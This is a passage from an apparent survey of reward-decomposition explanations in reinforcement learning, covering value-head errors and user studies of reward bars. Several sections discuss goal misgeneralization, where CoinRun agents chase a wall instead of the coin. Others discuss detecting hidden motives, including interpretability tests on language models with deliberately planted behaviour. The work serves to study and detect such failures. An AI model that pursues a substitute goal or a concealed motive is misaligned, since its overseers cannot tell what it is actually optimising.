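Component values can show the real reason for an agent's choice and still describe a future that the agent will not pursue. This happens when each head learns values as if the agent will act greedily for that head's component alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the problem on Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, which is small enough that they could calculate every component's correct value. Heads that learned values for a shared policy ended with almost no error, whether they used Q-learning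 or Sarsa. The separately greedy heads of the Hybrid Reward Architecture stayed far from the correct values for the policy their agent followed.

In the square below the treasure, the greedy agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would also have ended the episode, so the gold head predicted extra gold for every other move, as if the agent would go on to collect it. The treasure head predicted that the agent would still get the treasure after those moves, but the agent collected neither. The reward difference correctly shows that the higher gold prediction decided the choice, which helped the researchers find the fault. But reading it as a plan would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would collect the gold.

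Sarsa's heads can also be misleading, though less seriously, because they predict returns for the policy the agent followed in training, including its random exploratory moves. Near a cliff, they can predict falls that no longer happen once the agent stops exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues preferred shared-policy Q-learning for this reason. They proved that when values are stored in a table, its heads converge to the correct component values for the optimal policy, but if actions tie on total value, the component values may not settle.

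Cliffworld was an easy test because the network could learn a separate number for each square and action. In Lunar Lander, shared-policy heads made visible mistakes. The crash component can only be zero or negative, but after SAC-D had learned to land, its crash predictions moved back and forth across zero, so the head sometimes predicted a reward for crashing. The error was worst when MacGlashan and colleagues cut the replay buffer from a million steps to 20,000, perhaps because few crashes remained in it.

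Capping the head's targets at zero and penalising positive predictions corrected the error, but the policy learned no better or worse. An agent's good behaviour is therefore not evidence that each of its heads is right. If a head is wrong by the same amount for every action, its values are misleading, but its reward differences and influence are still correct.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found much larger errors of this kind in greedy heads, which predicted huge positive values for penalties. They traced these to the Adam optimiser, which produced small positive predictions early in training that bootstrapping then amplified. Checking the sign catches only errors that cross zero, but comparing each head's predictions with the returns the agent receives, as in the landing example, can catch others. Another survey, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues,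 2022), also suggests tracing which training experiences shaped each component's estimate, since designers can't tell from a chart of component values what to change.

An accurate head is informative only if its label is also correct. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read a reward function's code, identify its components and rewrite the function to return them separately. A person can check the new code against the original. When an algorithm discovers the components, as in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, there is no original breakdown to check them against. Many splits fit the same total reward, so a discovered head may mean different things in different runs.

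### Removing a reward from the sum

Reward differences and influence both assume that the agent's later behaviour stays the same. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that changing the weights on trained heads therefore doesn't show what an agent would do if trained with those weights.

Suppose the walking robot has learned to stand still after a long stride, because walking on risks a fall. The falls head then predicts zero for both the long stride and the short step, since the robot never takes that risk. Falls therefore contribute nothing to the reward difference between the two moves, and removing them from the sum changes neither total. But a robot trained without the fall penalty would walk on after a long stride. The penalty affects the robot's plan, but the falls values show this only at the second move, when the robot compares standing still with walking on. A penalty that an agent has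 learned to avoid can therefore look unimportant in most situations.

Retraining an agent without some of its rewards can change its behaviour drastically. In one experiment in *What Broke & Why*, a language-model agent trained only on the accuracy of its answers collapsed into making excessive tool calls, and the run ended after about 600 steps. Because the experiment removed every secondary reward at once, it doesn't show which of them had prevented the collapse. Experiments that remove one reward at a time are only partly finished, so *What Broke & Why* presents its account of what each reward does as a hypothesis.

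*BXRL* (2026) describes an alternative that changes the policy instead of the sum, searching for a policy that is as close as possible to the current one but shows more or less of some behaviour. For a simulated driver that collides too often, the search might find that the driver only needs to slow down more when another vehicle is close ahead. The method shows a change in behaviour directly, but it doesn't attribute the behaviour to individual reward components, and several equally small changes may exist.

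### When the policy and the critic disagree

SAC-D's heads directly affect its behaviour because the actor learns to choose actions that raise their total. This effect is weaker in methods such as PPO, which train the policy on the returns the agent received and use the critic mainly as a baseline. The influence measure also needs Q-values, but PPO's critic usually learns only state values.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports a clear disagreement between a PPO agent's policy and its critic. The researchers trained the agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

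The critic had also stopped tracking the coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the policy and the critic had learned the same substitute for the coin, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's predictions peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed them would have stopped there, but the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

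The game rewarded reaching the coin, the critic gave its highest values to places beside the wall, and the policy moved right. Splitting the critic would not have helped, because the game had only one reward, so the critic would still have had a single output, labeled "coin".

In this case, a designer could have noticed the problem by checking whether the policy's actions lead to states that the critic values highly. That check doesn't work if the policy and the critic learn the same wrong goal.

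### Goals that no component names

Each head predicts how much of a named reward the agent will receive, so no head covers a goal that the agent has learned but the designer has not listed. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that has learned to reach the right-hand end collects exactly as many coins as one that has learned to seek coins, so a coin head can be perfectly accurate for both.

Value heads also can't show whether an agent wants something for itself or only as a means to something else. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A chest head trained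 on the original levels would correctly give a high value to picking up a key whether the agent had learned to want chests or keys, because a key lets the agent open a chest.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can accept a policy that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then an acceptable policy can pursue the substitute in every level. For example, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, ε is 0.02, and the agent is meant to reach a coin that is away from the wall in 1 per cent of levels. A policy that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training can accept it.

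The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. This remedy changes the training levels, and splitting the reward into more parts would not replace it.

Component values can still help detect a wrong goal in new situations. If a coin head predicts a high return near the wall and no coin reward arrives, the mismatch shows that something has changed. The designer would then have to work out whether the head is wrong, the policy has a different goal, or both.

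### Few tests with a known answer

The most direct test would be to give an agent a known motive, hide that motive from the people or programs reading the component values, and see whether they could identify it. Little published work has done this for value heads, even in 2025 and 2026. Comparisons of any kind are uncommon in explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières reviewed 238 papers in the field, none later than 2024, and only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method.

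In the closest recent experiment, reported in *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split a reward model's score into contributions from 64 parts of the network, two in each of 32 layers. The contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from small terms for the input and a constant. To measure each part's causal importance, Nadaf replaced its activity on a better response with its activity on a worse one and recorded how much the score changed.

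A component's contribution to the difference in score did not predict the effect of replacing its activity. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for a model with a single score and −0.027 for ArmoRM, a model with 19 named objectives. In one example from the single-score model, a part of the last layer contributed 5.60 to the difference in score, more than any other part, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the activity of the corresponding part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31.

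Nadaf tested only one pair of responses for each quality in each model, so the exact correlations are uncertain. The parts were also layers, which feed into one another. Value heads feed only into the sum, so removing one head's output changes the total by exactly that head's weighted value. The warning applies more to the shared trunk, where changing one feature can affect several heads in ways that can't be predicted from any single head's value.

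Two other projects tested interpretability tools on language models with planted behaviour, though neither included component value heads. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tried four tools on 61 models. The tools generally performed poorly and needed extra help, such as access to a reference model, and the results depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule based on ten named fields. An investigator saw ten decisions, with or without output from an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on new cases. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could check whether a tool identified the fields that matter.

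Researchers could test value heads in a similar way. They could secretly reward a robot for staying near the left edge of a room, train heads only on its named rewards, and check whether the heads predict its choices. The robot would sometimes pick actions with a lower total value across the heads, which would show that the named rewards left out a motive but not what it was. An agent like the one in CoinRun would be harder to test, because its goal and the named reward favour the same actions throughout training.

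## Do people understand agents better when rewards are shown in parts?

Accurate component values are useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from them. Several experiments have tested this with reward bars, which are charts of each component's value for one or more actions, but they measure different outcomes. Predicting an agent's actions, ranking its priorities and trusting it appropriately need separate tests, because someone may be able to do one but not another. For example, someone who knows that a walking robot's choices depend more on the risk of falling than on speed can rank its priorities, but may not be able to predict its next step, which also depends on the ground ahead. Someone who can do both may still rely on the robot on ice, where it performs badly.

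### Predicting the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a game in which a tank must attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. The agent's reward had six components, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of object: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

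One group saw no explanations. The others saw reward bars, saliency maps (images that highlight the inputs that most affect a value), or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the tank's target, then saw its choice along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, based on the published statistics. Neither explanation alone produced a significant gain over no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The gap for saliency maps was about 0.31 standard deviations (p = 0.086).

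Reward bars helped less with prediction. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At another, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong, perhaps because the bars didn't show how much the tank's own health mattered.

The reward bars seemed to help at three decisions that involved enemy tanks, which the agent usually ignored. None of the agent's six reward components was named for tanks, which may have helped participants recognize this strategy. At the hardest of these decisions, 13 of the 19 people who predicted correctly had seen the bars. About half of all participants had seen them, so nine or ten would be expected by chance.

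*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a fuller account of the same experiment and also reports mental effort. People who saw reward bars rated the task 0.54 standard deviations more demanding than people who saw only saliency maps. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Many people who saw reward bars tried to predict the agent's choice by imagining its next set of bars. Those who saw only the bars also referred less often to the state of the game. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether reward bars helped people predict actions.

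### Ranking what an agent values

Reward bars are better suited to ranking an agent's priorities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with a driving simulator and Ms. Pac-Man. After screening, 127 participants remained for driving and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The driving agents had different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The Ms. Pac-Man agents gave different weights to pills, power pills, edible ghosts and dying. Participants compared two reward components at a time and chose the one the agent prioritised, or answered that it had no preference.

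Two of the four groups in each study saw reward bars. The researchers also varied which moments of play people saw, picking some at random and others with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments when the choice of action strongly affects the predicted return.

Reward bars significantly improved the rankings in both games, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. On its own, HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to reward bars brought no significant overall gain in either game. The groups with bars saw still images while the groups without bars watched short videos, which complicates the comparison.

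People found it harder to rank priorities that were close together. The table shows the share of correct answers for two such agents.

| What participants saw | Driving agent (8 points for speed, 5 for changing lanes) | Ms. Pac-Man agent that preferred ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

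The bars made a large difference for the driving agent. With the Ms. Pac-Man agent, no group scored above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers, and adding the bars to HIGHLIGHTS made almost no difference.

The Ms. Pac-Man study may also overstate the benefit of reward bars. Septon and colleagues judged each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, and the bars showed participants the same kind of information. The bars also showed values only for the chosen action. A component can have a large value but hardly affect the choice, like the walking robot's bonus for staying healthy. Participants who mistook a tall bar for a priority could therefore still have been marked correct.

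The researchers also checked whether splitting the reward had harmed learning. In the driving simulator, an ordinary agent earned an average reward of 38 and an agent with three heads earned 39. This is reassuring, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs. For Ms. Pac-Man, they relied on the Hybrid Reward Architecture's high score, but that came from an agent that used lookup tables and very different inputs.

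In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) combined reward bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Their method, COViz, makes a driving agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy for seven steps. The video shows this path alongside the one the agent took.

In the first experiment, 115 people each saw one type of explanation for three agents. In the second, 49 people saw a different type for each agent. The table gives the share of correct answers about the agents' priorities, and average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

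| Explanation | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Satisfaction, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of behaviour only | 31% | Not tested | 5.40 |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| Videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

Reward bars and videos together were significantly better than either alone in both experiments. Reward bars were not significantly better than videos, and people who saw only the bars got more than half of the answers wrong. The bars show which rewards the agent predicts, while the videos show what its choice leads to, so each can clear up something the other leaves ambiguous. In the second experiment, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first experiment didn't have this problem and gave almost the same result.

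### Satisfaction and trust

The people who saw only a summary were the most satisfied and the least accurate, so a designer who chose an explanation by its satisfaction rating would have picked the worst one for accuracy. The differences in satisfaction were not significant, so they don't show that explanations make people less satisfied. In the second experiment, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, although people were most accurate with it. One participant called it "too confusing for me".

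In the Ms. Pac-Man study, average satisfaction was 4.93 for random moments without bars and between 5.34 and 5.39 for the other three groups. HIGHLIGHTS alone raised satisfaction about as much as reward bars did. None of these experiments clearly shows reward bars increasing satisfaction without also improving understanding. More often, understanding improved and satisfaction stayed about the same.

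The experiments also didn't measure appropriate trust, which means relying on an agent where it performs well and not where it performs badly. Asking people how much they trust an agent isn't enough, because more trust is an improvement only where the agent performs well. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), for example, set out to test whether explanations increase trust, in a study with 70 participants.

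Other studies of explanations ask questions that come closer to measuring appropriate trust. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, asked people whether they would let an agent make particular decisions for them. Researchers could compare the answers with how well the agent handles those decisions. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, looked at whether users can tell if an update has improved an agent.

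People who can rank an agent's priorities correctly may still make such decisions badly. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants saw how a game image would have to change for the agent to act differently. This helped them understand the agents' strategies, but it didn't help them choose the right agent for a task. The study didn't use reward bars, but it shows why researchers can't treat a good ranking score as evidence of appropriate trust.

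### When the bars are wrong

The tank experiment had an unintended flaw. The agent learned with Sarsa while it was still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units. Its heads therefore predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked an enemy. After training, the agent seemed to attack friendly units only when it had no other option, so many of these predictions were wrong.

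Eight participants pointed out the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. The bars therefore made the flaw visible, but about seven in eight people who saw them did not mention it.

Septon and colleagues may also have shown people misleading values. They updated each head separately, as in the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so the heads could predict rewards the agent would never collect. Amitai and colleagues based their bars on the same architecture. Neither group reports comparing the heads' predictions with the rewards the agents then received. The driving agents also lost 3 points for a crash, but crashes had no bar of their own. Participants still ranked priorities better with the bars, so any errors usually did not hide the order of the components.

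These experiments didn't deliberately vary the quality of the heads, so they can't show how easily a bad head misleads people. SAC-D's Lunar Lander agent would suit a test of this, because correcting its faulty crash head didn't change how well the policy performed. Researchers could show one group the faulty values and another the corrected ones, while both watched almost the same behaviour.

### From a few components to dozens

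The tank game had six components and four actions, so it needed 24 reward bars, one for each component of each action. A robot with 20 reward components would need 100 bars to compare only five movements. The driving studies had three components and five actions, and the Ms. Pac-Man study had four components but showed bars for only one action. Anderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would extend to games such as StarCraft II, which has hundreds of possible decisions at any moment.

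Designers could show fewer bars, for instance by using Juozapaitis and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations, but these experiments didn't test that. Saulières lists a 2023 method that combines reward decomposition with a hierarchical policy, which breaks a task into sub-tasks. If each sub-task involves only a few rewards, people might have fewer to compare at once.

Reward components can also be explained in words. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* gives a robot arm's component values to a language model, which answers questions such as why the arm chose one object over another. Lay users may find this easier than reading a chart, but a fluent answer can leave out the numbers that would reveal a mistake, such as a positive value for a penalty.

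The findings are even harder to apply to language models. A language model chooses each token from many thousands, while users usually want an explanation of the whole response. Models trained with GRPO also have no value heads to display. A reward model that scores named attributes could provide bars comparing two finished responses, but the bars would show how the responses scored, not why the language model wrote them.

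### Do developers gain more than lay users?

Developers would probably benefit more than the participants in these experiments did, because they know what each component is meant to do, can study an agent for days and can change its reward. The participants learned about an unfamiliar agent in a single session and had no control over it.

The best evidence comes from diagnoses like the two that led MacGlashan and colleagues to make repairs. Anderson and colleagues traced the exaggerated penalties in the tank game to Sarsa, a diagnosis that required knowing how the agent learned. But in each case the people who made the diagnosis had also built the system, and they did not compare themselves with developers who had only the total value. These cases therefore show that component values can help an expert, but not how much.

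Developers may have an advantage partly because they work systematically. After the tank experiment, the Oregon State group moved from reward bars to an agent that plans ahead and can show the futures it considered. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe a later test with experienced gamers who had no background in AI. Everyone saw the same type of explanation, but some also worked through a fixed series of questions about what should happen, what did happen and why. The participants who used the questions reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Giving lay users a procedure may therefore help them find many more faults.

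In the tank experiment, engineering students and experienced gamers wrote better descriptions of the agent than other participants did, but only among people who didn't see reward bars. The bars may have given the other participants information that the engineering students and gamers had worked out for themselves. However, engineering students are not AI developers, and the experiment excluded computer science students, who would have been closest to them.
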